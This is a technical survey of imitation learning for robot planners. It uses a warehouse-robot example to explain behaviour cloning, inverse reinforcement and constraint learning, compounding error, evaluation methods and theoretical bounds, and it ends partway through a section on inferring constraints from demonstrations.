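# Learning to plan from expert demonstrations, and how the results fail to be safe

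## What planners learn from expert demonstrations

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, is a family of methods in which engineers record an expert performing a task and fit a computer model to the recording. The expert is usually a person but can be an older control program. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) observe in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that people can often demonstrate a task they could not program. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) add in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that the alternatives carry risks. A machine can exploit a badly written goal in ways nobody intended, and a machine that learns by trial and error will make mistakes as it learns.

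The best-known early case is ALVINN, a road-following system that Carnegie Mellon University presented in 1988. Osa and colleagues report that its neural network took in a 30-by-32-pixel image, passed it through a single layer of five units and chose among 30 outputs. This small network drove a vehicle across North America.

Competent experts stay out of trouble, so their demonstrations show little of what trouble looks like or how to get out of it. How much this matters depends on whether the planner uses the demonstrations to learn a rule for acting, a goal, a set of prohibitions or a description of what each action does.

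### Terms, and a warehouse

A warehouse robot carries goods between bays. For its first weeks, a person steers it by remote control while a computer logs every trip. An open stairwell lies on the 20-metre straight line between bay A and bay B, so the person always takes a 30-metre route around it. On the far side of the building is a loading edge, a drop of more than a metre with no rail. No delivery leads there, so no logged route comes near it, and nobody tells the robot about either hazard.

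Planning means choosing actions by first working out their consequences. A state describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, which way it faces, what it carries, and what surrounds it. Strictly, a state should contain everything that affects what happens next. The robot's cameras capture only part of this, which engineers call an observation. An action is something the robot can do in a state, such as advancing a metre or turning left. A trajectory is the alternating sequence of states and actions from the start of a trip to its end, and a demonstration is a trajectory that the expert produced.

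A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, including states that nobody ever recorded. A reward is a number attached to states and actions; a planner adds up the rewards along each trajectory and picks the trajectory with the highest total. In the warehouse, the reward can subtract one point per metre travelled. A constraint is a limit on top of the reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hard constraints, which every trajectory has to satisfy, from soft constraints, which limit the expected amount of violation and so allow a serious violation if it is unlikely enough. Staying out of a stairwell should be a hard constraint.

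Self-driving researchers also use the word "planner" more loosely, for neural networks that turn camera images directly into a path for the next few seconds, with no visible search through alternatives. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys planners of this type.

### Policy, reward, constraint, action model

Behaviour cloning turns the recordings into a policy. In goes a list of pairs, each made up of a state $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the person took in it. Out comes a function $\pi_\theta$, typically a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training picks the parameters that make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

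$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs. The logarithm makes confident mistakes expensive. A recorded action to which the policy gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. If the person turned left at a crossing in nine recordings out of ten, the best-fitting policy turns left there with probability 0.9. The destination has to be part of the input. As Guan and colleagues note for cars, the same view of a junction calls for different actions depending on where the trip is going.

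After training, the robot feeds its current state to the policy and executes the resulting action without predicting where it leads. The formula covers only recorded states, so training does not penalize the policy's output anywhere else. Training also penalizes a wrong turn beside a drop exactly as much as one in an open aisle. The cloned policy therefore reproduces the detour round the stairwell without containing any information about the stairwell. If a parked pallet forces the robot off its usual route and towards the stairs or the loading edge, its next action is whatever the network extrapolates.

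Inverse reinforcement learning uses the expert's trajectories, usually with a model or simulator of how actions change states, to look for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would have been optimal. A planner can then search for high-reward behaviour in places the expert never went. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a cloned policy can learn to turn right at a particular city junction, but it has no basis for choosing a turn at a junction the driver never visited. A learner that recovers a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan routes through new streets.

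Many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour, because it makes every route equally good. The algorithms therefore need an extra principle for choosing among rewards, such as taking the least committal one consistent with the demonstrations.

In the warehouse, the detour loses ten points more than the straight line. Any stairwell penalty above ten would explain why the person took the detour, as would a large enough bonus for wide aisles, if the detour has them. Suppose the learner chooses a penalty of 11, and months later new shelving lengthens the detour to 35 metres. The straight line now loses 20 + 11 = 31 points and the detour loses 35, so the planner sends the robot down the stairs. Liu and colleagues use two abstract paths to make the same argument: a change in the rewards can outweigh a learned penalty, while a learned prohibition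 stays in force. The recordings provide almost no information about the loading edge, because the person's route between the bays would be the best one with anything from a modest bonus to a very large penalty there.

Inverse constraint learning uses expert trajectories and a known reward to infer which states or actions are off limits. A planner then maximises that reward while avoiding them. Liu and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop. The algorithm plans the best route under the prohibitions found so far. If the expert took a lower-reward route instead, something along the planned route must be off limits, so the algorithm adds a prohibition and plans again, until the planned route matches the demonstrated one.

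In the warehouse, the algorithm first plans the 20-metre line. The person had good reason to take that line but never did, so the algorithm marks cells in the middle of it as forbidden. The next plan clips a corner of the stairwell at, say, 22 metres, and the algorithm forbids that corner too. The loop ends when the forbidden cells form a barrier that makes the 30-metre route the best one left. This result depends on the assumed reward. If the person had gone round because the floor was smoother, the loop would have closed off a harmless strip in the same way.

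The algorithm never forbids the loading edge. No route between the bays that passes the edge is shorter than 30 metres, so forbidding the edge would not help explain how the person drove. Liu and colleagues draw a similar case on a grid. A barrier across the middle explains the expert's detour, while barriers at the top and bottom also fit the recording but have little influence on the path. Many methods prefer the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the behaviour. This preference is sensible, because an algorithm without it could forbid every state the expert did not visit, but it leaves the edge permitted.

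An action model describes, for each action, when the robot can execute it (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects). The learner infers these from triples of state, action and next state, written in a fixed vocabulary of facts such as "the robot is at cell 12" and "cell 13 has a floor". A symbolic planner is a program that searches these descriptions for a sequence of actions whose predicted result meets the goal. The model does not include the expert's goals, so it remains usable when the goals change.

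Here the detour gives the learner no information. The data contain no triple in which the robot drove onto the stairs or over the edge, so the learner cannot distinguish the two hazards. The outcome depends on how the learner treats conditions that held in every recording, such as the presence of a floor. A permissive learner may drop that condition as irrelevant, in which case its planner will route the robot across both drops and predict a safe arrival. A cautious learner keeps the condition as a requirement and rules out both routes, which is the idea behind the guarantees for "safe" action models. But if the lights were on during every trip and the vocabulary mentions lights, a cautious learner also rules out driving in the dark. Caution also works only if someone included "has a floor" in the vocabulary.

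### Coverage, and three ways to fail

The coverage of a set of demonstrations is the part of the state space they visit. It depends on speed and heading as well as position. If a person drove down an aisle a hundred times at walking pace, always near the middle, those demonstrations don't cover the states of a robot that enters it fast and at an angle.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. It can come from outside, as when somebody moves the shelves, or from the learned policy itself. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2025 survey, explains that in behaviour cloning the training states come from running the demonstrator's policy, while the states in use come from running the learned one. The two sets differ unless the learned policy copies the demonstrator's perfectly.

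A robot drifts when small differences between its driving and the expert's grow. If it takes a corner ten centimetres wide, it reaches a position where the expert never drove, so its next action is a slightly worse guess and takes it wider still. Researchers call this compounding error, and Guan and colleagues describe cars that leave their route or crash because of it. The cause was already visible in ALVINN, whose network got no examples of steering back from the verge because human drivers stay close to the middle of the lane.

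The severity of drift depends partly on the amount of data. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports on simulated tasks in which a robot executes several actions between observations. With 100 demonstrations, compounding errors strongly influenced the best number of actions to execute before observing again; with 200 to 1,000, their influence was comparatively modest. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) looks less reassuring. Its experiments introduced an error and tracked whether it grew or shrank. States in which the error reliably shrank were uncommon, and growth was common wherever the rate could be determined. The findings are compatible, because more data can make departures from the demonstrations rarer without making the remaining ones less harmful. The usual remedy, which Gammelli and colleagues describe, is to let the learner act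 and have the expert supply the right action for the states the learner reaches.

A planner can fail without drifting from the demonstrations if it learns a wrong rule that happens to fit them. Suppose a yellow sign hangs where the demonstrated detour begins. "Turn left at the yellow sign" and "turn left before the stairwell" fit the recordings equally well, but if somebody moves the sign, a robot that learned the first rule will turn in the wrong place, even in a familiar aisle. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier result in which a small network matched the best scores of the time on a standard set of driving recordings, using only the car's own speed and acceleration and no information about the road. Carrying on as before predicts a human driver's next few seconds fairly well, but it is a terrible way to drive because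 it ignores the road.

The loading edge, which fits neither description, is an unexhibited hazard, meaning a danger that never came up in the demonstrations or had no visible effect on the expert's behaviour. The robot could copy the person perfectly, using the right rule, and still go over the edge the first time a new bay opens on that side of the building. Whether a hazard is unexhibited depends partly on the learner. Avoiding the stairwell adds ten metres to every trip, which a constraint learner with the right reward can use as evidence of the hazard but an action-model learner cannot.

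These failures are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. More trips along the same routes tend to reduce drift, but they do not help with the yellow sign unless somebody varies where it hangs. They also do not help with the edge, however many weeks the person keeps driving, because a good driver with no reason to go there will stay away.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the policy's predicted actions with the expert's on recorded states, without executing the predictions. If the policy predicts a left turn where the expert went straight, the tester notes an error and moves to the next recorded state, which is still on the expert's route. A closed-loop test executes the policy's actions, so each action affects the states that follow.

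An open-loop test therefore cannot reveal drift. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in closed loop, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that arise during execution. It is also hard to tell from an open-loop test whether a planner is timid or reckless. *WorkIng* (2026), a set of test scenes from highway work zones, shows why. In a replay, the log fixes how far the car gets, so no planner can trade safety for progress.

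The two tests can rank planners very differently. Wang and colleagues gathered published results for driving planners that had been through both. For seven of them, they compared the open-loop error (the distance between the predicted path and the human driver's) with a closed-loop driving score (the share of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for infractions). The rank correlation was −0.36. A negative correlation is expected, since a smaller error should go with a higher score, but with seven planners a correlation of this size is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.43). The planner with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score.

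Another open-loop measure predicted closed-loop scores much better. The NAVSIM benchmark takes the planner's predicted path for the next four seconds and checks it for collisions, for leaving the drivable area and for progress, among other things, instead of measuring its distance from the human's path. Across eight planners, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score, though eight is a small number and the figures come from different papers with different set-ups. The closed-loop score is also not purely a measure of safety. Progress along the route was the component that best predicted it, at 0.83, while the collision component reached 0.45. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to the fact that all eight planners already score close to the maximum on collisions.

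Closed-loop tests need a simulator unless they run in the real world. *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, lists the usual weaknesses of simulators: people often design the scenarios by hand, and the simulated road users may behave unrealistically. *DriveE2E* instead replays the recorded movements of real traffic around the tested car, but this traffic doesn't react to the car. A simulator also can't test at all for an unexhibited hazard that its builders left out. For example, a robot that would drive straight over a warehouse's loading edge will pass if the simulated warehouse doesn't include that edge.

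Robotics papers also use "open-loop" to mean that a robot executes several predicted actions before observing again. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) uses this sense in reporting that open-loop control often beats closed-loop control. A robot can run open-loop in this sense during a closed-loop test.

### Proofs, experiments and field records

A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried, and it can show that a certain kind of recording could never reveal a certain kind of hazard. It cannot establish whether those assumptions hold in a particular warehouse, such as whether the person drove the best permitted route or whether the recorded state omits something that matters. A controlled experiment can identify the cause of a failure by changing one thing at a time, such as the position of the yellow sign, but it covers only the situations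 the experimenters thought to set up. Records of deployed systems can reveal dangers nobody thought of, but they seldom show what would have happened otherwise, they depend on who has to report what, and a clean record proves less than it seems to. If a robot completes a thousand independent and similar trips without an accident, the true accident rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as about three in a thousand, and that bound does not apply to a different kind of trip, such as one towards the loading edge.

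## Proofs about copying an expert's actions

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that drift can make the performance gap between a cloned policy and the expert grow with the square of the task's length. Much of the later theory changes one of the assumptions behind that result.

### From errors per step to cost per trip

Let a trip last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. For example, a step spent at the bottom of the stairs after a fall might have a cost of 1. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a trip under policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone picks a different action from the expert in the states the expert reaches at step $t$. Their average over the trip is $\varepsilon$, which an open-loop test estimates.

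Now picture two identical robots that start in the same place and meet the same chance events. The expert drives one and the clone drives the other. Until they first choose different actions they are in the same state, so the first disagreement must happen in a state that the expert reached. The probability that it happens at step $i$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_i$, and the probability that it has happened by step $t$ is at most

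$$\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\dots+\varepsilon_t \le T\varepsilon$$

Before the first disagreement the two robots pay the same. Afterwards the clone may be somewhere that no demonstration covers, so the proof assumes the worst: the clone pays 1 more than the expert on every remaining step. The expected extra cost at any one step is then at most $T\varepsilon$, and adding up the $T$ steps gives

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

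If a clone picks the wrong action 1 per cent of the time on a trip of 100 steps, the bound on its extra cost is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$. A trip of 100 steps can't cost more than 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. For the bound to guarantee an extra cost of at most 10, the error rate has to fall to 0.1 per cent, and if the trips become twice as long, it has to fall to a quarter of that.

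In general, nobody can improve on the assumption that a single mistake ruins the rest of the trip, although it looks too pessimistic. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, recount an example in which the clone's cost is exactly $(1-\varepsilon T)J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$. This is the cost of a clone that makes a mistake on the first step of a fraction $\varepsilon T$ of its trips and incurs the full cost of $T$ on each of them. With the numbers above, that fraction is 1, so the clone makes one mistake per trip, always on the first step, and its average error rate is still only 1 per cent.

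Mistakes spread evenly over the trip do less damage. If the clone has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, its expected extra cost is at most about 37 out of 100. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, whose formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps at the same error rate. So $T^2\varepsilon$ can overstate the damage by a factor of about three, but an average error rate doesn't show whether it does, because it doesn't measure when the mistakes happen.

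### DAgger, and what recovery means

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, that trains the policy on the states it will reach. In the first round, the expert drives and the learner clones the recordings. In the second, the learner drives, and the expert labels each state it reached with the action he or she would have taken. The learner then trains again on the original recordings and the newly labelled states together. Later rounds repeat this process, adding to the dataset each time, and the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation. The expert can also take the controls for a share of the steps in the early rounds, when the learner performs worst.

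The guarantee for a policy trained this way depends on a second quantity, $u$. This is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost, in any state the learner reaches, if the expert drives for the rest of the trip. Foster and colleagues call a similar quantity the recoverability parameter.

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Compare a trip in which the learner drives the first $t$ steps and the expert the rest with a trip in which the learner hands over one step earlier. The two differ only in who acts at step $t$, and they reach that step in the same states. If the learner would choose the expert's action there, nothing changes. If not, the cost rises by at most $u$. There are $T$ such replacements between a trip driven wholly by the expert and one driven wholly by the learner, so

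$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

With $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $u = 2$, the extra cost is at most 2, compared with 100 under the earlier bound. If a single mistake can spoil the whole trip, $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound is again about $T^2\varepsilon$.

The $\varepsilon$ in this formula is the error rate in the states the learner reaches, which change whenever the policy changes. Cloning instead minimises the error rate in the expert's states. Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, with unlimited data in each round, at least one of the trained policies has an error rate in its own states close to that of the best single policy on the pooled data. If no policy in the class fits the expert's answers in all the unusual states the learner reaches, the error rate stays high and the guarantee is weak.

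DAgger can make training unsafe because the expert labels only the states that the learner reaches. To learn what to do one metre from the top step of a stairwell and facing it, the robot has to drive there under a policy that hasn't yet learned to turn back. The expert can do some of the driving, but Ross and colleagues found that the version in which the expert drives only in the first round often performs best. The bound applies only to the finished policy and doesn't account for anything the robot breaks during training.

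The recoverability condition also fails when the harm is permanent. If the robot clips a shelf, the person can straighten it out within a few steps, so $u$ is small. If it falls down the stairs, no driver can bring it back, and $u$ is as large as the number of steps remaining. DAgger therefore improves on cloning most when a person can correct the mistake.

### Counting trips instead of steps

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that the difference between the two bounds came largely from the way people had analysed cloning. For years, the bounds had seemed to show that cloning needs far more data than DAgger on long tasks. The theorem concerns cloning with the logarithmic loss, the loss described earlier for the warehouse robot.

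In a simplified version of the argument, the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, each of which always takes the same action in the same state, and the expert's policy is one of them. The logarithmic loss gives an infinite penalty to any candidate that contradicts even one recorded action, so after $n$ recorded trips, only candidates that match every recorded action remain.

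Consider a candidate that would part ways with the expert somewhere on a fraction $p$ of trips. It survives $n$ recordings with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. The chance that any of the $|\Pi|$ candidates this bad survives is at most $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$. This drops below a chosen failure probability $\delta$ once $p$ exceeds $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. So, with probability $1-\delta$, the learned policy follows the expert from start to finish on all but that fraction of trips. If the total cost of a trip lies between 0 and $R$, then

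$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le R\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy. The number of steps has dropped out.

Suppose there are a million candidates, 2,000 recorded trips and a 1 per cent chance that the bound fails. Then at most about 0.9 per cent of trips contain any disagreement. If each of 100 steps can cost 1, so that $R = 100$, the extra cost is at most 0.92. In the older analysis, the same 0.9 per cent bounds the error rate per step and is multiplied by $T^2$, which gives 92.

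Both steps of the older analysis are correct, and neither can be improved on its own, but their worst cases can't happen together. The error rate per step reaches 0.9 per cent only if the clone disagrees with the expert at every step of its bad trips. But the loss reaches the full $T^2\varepsilon$ only if each bad trip contains a single disagreement, at the start, which would make the error rate per step a hundred times smaller.

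Foster and colleagues state two conditions for their bound to be "horizon-independent". First, the range $R$ must stay fixed as the task gets longer, as it does when a trip earns one point for a delivery and nothing otherwise. If the learner can lose a point at every step, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the trip, which matches DAgger's bound under good recoverability. Second, the policy must use the same rule at every step. A learner that fits a separate rule for each of 100 steps has 100 times as much to learn, and the bound again grows with the square of the horizon.

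The candidates must also include the expert's policy, an assumption known as realisability. This fails if, for example, the person steering the warehouse robot listens for forklifts but the robot has only a camera, because no policy can then reproduce what the person did. The guarantee weakens if the expert sometimes acts at random. In the worst case, when a penalty is possible at each step, the number of demonstrations again has to grow with the square of the horizon.

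Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with the total reward rescaled so that it did not depend on task length. As the tasks got longer, the gap between the clone's reward and the expert's stayed the same or shrank slightly. Results from simple text-generation experiments were more mixed. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the class of policies, querying the expert as DAgger does cannot in general improve on log-loss cloning. They discussed other ways DAgger can help, and accepted that cloned policies can be unstable in practice.

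### When actions are continuous

A robot can match the expert exactly when it chooses between "left" and "right", but almost never when it chooses a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this mismatch can make errors grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in machines that look easy to control.

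"Easy to control" has a precise meaning here. Take two runs of the same machine, with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and actions $a_t$ and $a'_t$. The machine is exponentially stable if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$ such that

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\|a_k-a'_k\|$$

The effect of each past difference is multiplied by $\rho$ at every step. With $\rho = 0.9$, about a tenth of it is left after 22 steps. Control engineers call the machine open-loop stable if differences fade this way under any fixed sequence of actions, and closed-loop stable if they do so when the expert's policy chooses the actions. These terms describe the machine and are unrelated to open-loop and closed-loop tests.

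Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of problems with both kinds of stability and a smooth expert who never acts at random. In these problems a learner can copy the expert's actions in the expert's states with an average error $\varepsilon_n$ that shrinks as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows. They then considered every learner whose policy is "simple". Such a policy uses only the current state, responds smoothly to it, and adds at most random noise of the same kind everywhere. On at least one problem in the family, the cost of running any such policy exceeds the expert's by at least a constant times

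$$\min\left\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit how sharply the policy can respond to a change of state. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The second term caps the growth.

A small example from the proof shows where the growth comes from. The state is a pair of numbers, which can stand for a sideways offset $x$ and a heading $y$, and the learner doesn't know which of two machines it has. With one choice of the constants, the offset evolves as

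$$x_{\text{next}} = 1.5x + 0.75y + a \qquad\text{or}\qquad x_{\text{next}} = -0.875x + 0.75y + a$$

where $a$ is the sideways part of the action. Left alone, both machines settle down. In the first one, an offset changes the heading in a way that pushes the offset back. The expert on the first machine chooses $a = -1.5x - 0.75y$, and the expert on the second chooses $a = 0.875x - 0.75y$. Each cancels the offset in a single step.

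The demonstrations start with $x = 0$ and the expert keeps it there, so they never contain an offset and show only that $a = -0.75y$. A faithful copy therefore has the form $a = kx - 0.75y$, where the data don't determine $k$. Each step of the copy multiplies the offset by $1.5 + k$ on the first machine and by $k - 0.875$ on the second. Whatever $k$ is, the sizes of these two multipliers add up to at least 2.375, so one of them has size at least 1.19. On that machine, an offset of a tenth of a millimetre grows to about half a metre in 50 steps.

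Another part of the construction creates the initial offset by requiring the learner to copy a curved rule that no finite number of demonstrations determines exactly. Doing nothing would be safe, since both machines are stable on their own, but it would copy the expert poorly. Copying the expert cancels the effect of the heading that kept the first machine stable.

The result applies to any training method that uses only the recordings. This includes inverse reinforcement learning without further access to the machine, and learning when the true reward is already given. In simulations of the construction, the clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its error in execution rose. Random actions ended up doing better than all the learned policies.

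Simchowitz and colleagues also proved a stronger negative result for machines that are stable only while the expert steers. For these machines, the error can double at every step, up to a cap, and no learner can avoid this using only the expert's recordings if the state has enough dimensions. Another theorem shows that ordinary cloning avoids exponential error growth when the expert's steering stabilises the machine and the demonstrations spread smoothly around the expert's usual path. The difficulty therefore comes partly from expert demonstrations that vary too little.

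### Why the two results agree

Foster's bound depends on how many trips include an action that differs from the expert's. When the actions are steering angles, nearly every trip does, since 14.2 degrees and 14.2003 degrees are different actions. Simchowitz and colleagues make this precise with a small learning problem, in which the learner has to recover an unknown curve of limited steepness from $n$ noiseless points. Its average distance from the curve can shrink like $1/n$, but in the worst case the probability that it gets a new point exactly right is zero, however large $n$ is. The fraction $p$ in the counting argument is then 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

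A learner that outputs continuous actions can only get close to the expert's actions, and whether small errors stay small depends on the machine being controlled. For a policy that picks words or chess moves, the counting argument works without any assumption about stability.

The lower bound is consistent with the result for Foster's walking robot, which has continuous actions but whose error did not grow with the horizon. The bound proves that error grows with the horizon for some machines, and the walker need not be one of them. It rules out a general guarantee that a stable machine and a smooth expert are enough to prevent this growth.

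### Acting in chunks and adding noise

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices in robotics prevent the exponential growth in error, each under different conditions.

One of these is action chunking, in which the policy outputs a sequence of $\ell$ actions and the robot carries them all out before observing again. It helps when the machine is open-loop stable. In the two-machine example, the trouble came from measuring the offset at every step and applying the wrong correction. During a chunk the robot applies no correction, so the machine's own stability shrinks the offset. The chunk has to be long enough for this shrinking to outweigh any magnification when the robot acts on its next observation. If acting on a new observation can magnify the offset fivefold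 and the offset shrinks by a tenth per step, 16 steps are enough, since $0.9^{16}$ is less than a fifth.

Under this condition, Zhang and colleagues bound the total squared distance between the learner's trajectory and the expert's by a constant times the learner's squared error on the demonstrations, and the constant does not grow with $T$. The robot must execute the chunk, because predicting 16 actions and using only the first does not solve the original problem. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the learned policy would be stable on some model of the machine, though the model may be wrong. They acknowledge that ordinary training doesn't explicitly enforce this stability.

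Their experiments are consistent with the theory both when its stability assumption holds and when it doesn't. On a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. The policy set target positions for the robot's hand, and a fast low-level controller tracked them, which made the combined system stable. On a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking made performance much worse. Because the theorem assumes open-loop stability, engineers have to establish it for each machine before they rely on chunking.

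The other habit is to disturb the expert while recording. The expert chooses an action, the machine carries out that action plus a small random push, and the computer logs the action the expert chose. The push moves the machine slightly off course, so the next log entry contains the expert's correction. In the two-machine example, one sideways push shows whether the expert responds to an offset $x$ with $-1.5x$ or $+0.875x$, which is the only information the learner lacked.

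Noise injection works even if the machine is unstable on its own, provided that the expert's steering stabilises it. The machine and the policies must also be smooth, and the noise must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth they are. If half the recordings are noisy and half are clean, the squared distance between the learner's trajectory and the expert's is at most a constant times $T$ times the learner's squared error on that mixture. The clean half matters because the noise shifts the whole path, and a learner trained only on shifted paths can retain an error that no amount of data removes.

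Disturbing the expert during recording avoids the doubling theorem, which covers only recordings of an undisturbed expert. Unlike DAgger, this method needs only one round of data collection, and the half-trained policy never takes control. In simulated running tasks it performed about as well as DAgger. Recording the disturbed action instead of the intended one ruined the result when the noise was large. Random pushes are the simplest disturbance, but engineers can also choose disturbances that target the learner's weak points.

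For the warehouse, the proofs' assumptions matter more than the rate. The smoothness and recovery assumptions both fail at the top of a staircase, where a centimetre separates a small correction from a fall. If the demonstrated route stays two metres from the stairs, the robot learns from pushes of a few centimetres how to return to that route, but it gets no examples from the top step. Larger pushes would provide those examples, but someone would have to accept the risk.

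### Rounding the actions

Another apparent solution is to round continuous actions to discrete ones, which engineers call quantisation. Many vision-language-action models, large networks that map camera images and an instruction to robot actions, do this so that they can predict actions the way a language model predicts words. Quantisation makes exact agreement possible again, but the robot executes a rounded version of what the expert did, and Simchowitz and colleagues warned that rounding errors can themselves grow exponentially.

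Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, worked out when they don't. Their main theorem needs a stable machine and a policy that is smooth in a probabilistic sense, meaning that it gives nearly the same probabilities to each action in neighbouring states. Such a policy, when slightly off course, will probably do what it would have done on course. For an expert who acts partly at random, the extra cost is then at most of order

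$$T\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}} + T^2\varepsilon_q$$

where $\varepsilon_q$ is the rounding error. More demonstrations shrink the first term and leave the second untouched. If an action between −1 and 1 falls into one of 256 equal bins, the rounding error is at most 0.004, and over 100 steps the second term comes to about 39, leaving out constants. That is much better than exponential growth but still a lot on a scale that ends at 100.

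The choice of bins affects safety. Equal bins limit the error for every possible action. Some systems instead train a network to find an efficient code for the expert's actions, which needs to be accurate only on average over the demonstrations. Cao and Xie constructed a case in which the robot loses a fixed amount at every step, even though the learned code has a tiny average error, the robot is stable, the expert is smooth and the data are unlimited. An open-loop check of the code on expert data would not have detected the problem.

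Cao and Xie also offer a remedy that removes one factor of $T$ from the rounding term and drops the smoothness condition. The learner trains a simulator alongside the policy, runs the policy in the simulator from the true starting state, and then executes the resulting actions on the real machine. In the basic version, the robot makes no observations between the start and end of the trip. The theorem allows this because it assumes strong stability and an accurate simulator, but a warehouse robot driven this way would hit a pallet left in the aisle. Cao and Xie suggest using the method over short stretches, which would make it resemble action chunking.

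### What the bounds compare

All of these theorems compare the learner's cost with the expert's. If the expert clips a shelf on one trip in 200, a perfect copy does too, with zero extra cost. Foster and colleagues state that their expert can be any policy, good or bad. The bounds are also on averages, so an expected extra cost of 1 on a 100-step trip could mean a slight scrape on every trip or a total loss on one trip in a hundred.

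The theorems also assume that the deployed machine's trips start from the same range of situations as the recorded ones and have the same destinations, and that the machine and the building behave as they did during the recordings. Under those assumptions the loading edge causes no harm, because neither the person nor a good copy goes near it. A clone with $\varepsilon = 0$ satisfies the strictest bound in this section even though it contains no information about the drop.

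The two-machine argument also applies here. Suppose two warehouses differ only at the far side, where one has the loading edge and the other has a level floor. The recordings from both are identical, so a learner that uses only the recordings will produce the same policy, or the same odds of each policy, in either building. When a new bay opens beyond that spot, driving straight across is correct in one building and destroys the robot in the other. Small pushes along the usual routes would not reveal which building the robot is in, and DAgger would get the missing label only after the robot had driven to the edge.

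## Proofs about inferring constraints from safe behaviour

Constraint inference starts from the fact that the person took the 30-metre detour although a 20-metre route was available. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) shows that, without further assumptions, a learner can prove from this at most that a thin strip just inside the hazard's edge is unsafe.

### Cheaper routes as evidence

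Their learner receives the demonstrations, the cost that the expert was minimising, a model of how the robot moves, and the start and goal of each trip. It assumes that the expert took the cheapest trajectory that breaks no constraint. Now take any other trajectory with the same start and goal that the robot could physically follow and that costs less. If it broke no constraint, the expert would have taken it, so it must break one that nobody told the learner about. For a demonstration $\xi^*$ with cost $c(\xi^*)$, every trajectory in the set

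$$\{\xi : c(\xi) < c(\xi^*) \text{ and } \xi \text{ obeys the known constraints}\}$$

is therefore unsafe. The learner gets examples of unsafe trips without anyone having to drive down the stairs.

To locate the hazard, the learner divides the floor into cells and gives each cell $z$ an unknown $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Each demonstration and each cheaper trajectory supplies one condition:

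$$\sum_{z \in \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z \in \text{cheaper trajectory}} O(z) \ge 1$$

Every cell on a demonstrated route is safe, and at least one cell is unsafe on each route that scores better on the planning objective. An integer program is a problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. A solver for such programs looks for a way to label the cells safe or unsafe that meets all the conditions, and the cells labelled unsafe form a candidate unsafe set. To check whether the data prove a particular cell unsafe, the learner labels that cell 0, meaning safe, and runs the solver again. If no solution remains, the cell is unsafe in every candidate set.

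A long, lower-cost route provides little information about which cells are unsafe. If the straight line between the bays crosses 20 undetermined cells, there are $2^{20}$ ways to label them, and the condition excludes only the one in which all 20 are safe. A trajectory that differs from the demonstration at a single point is much more useful. If it has a lower cost, that point must be unsafe, because every other point on it is safe. Chou and colleagues therefore generate many small variations on pieces of each demonstration as well as whole alternative routes.

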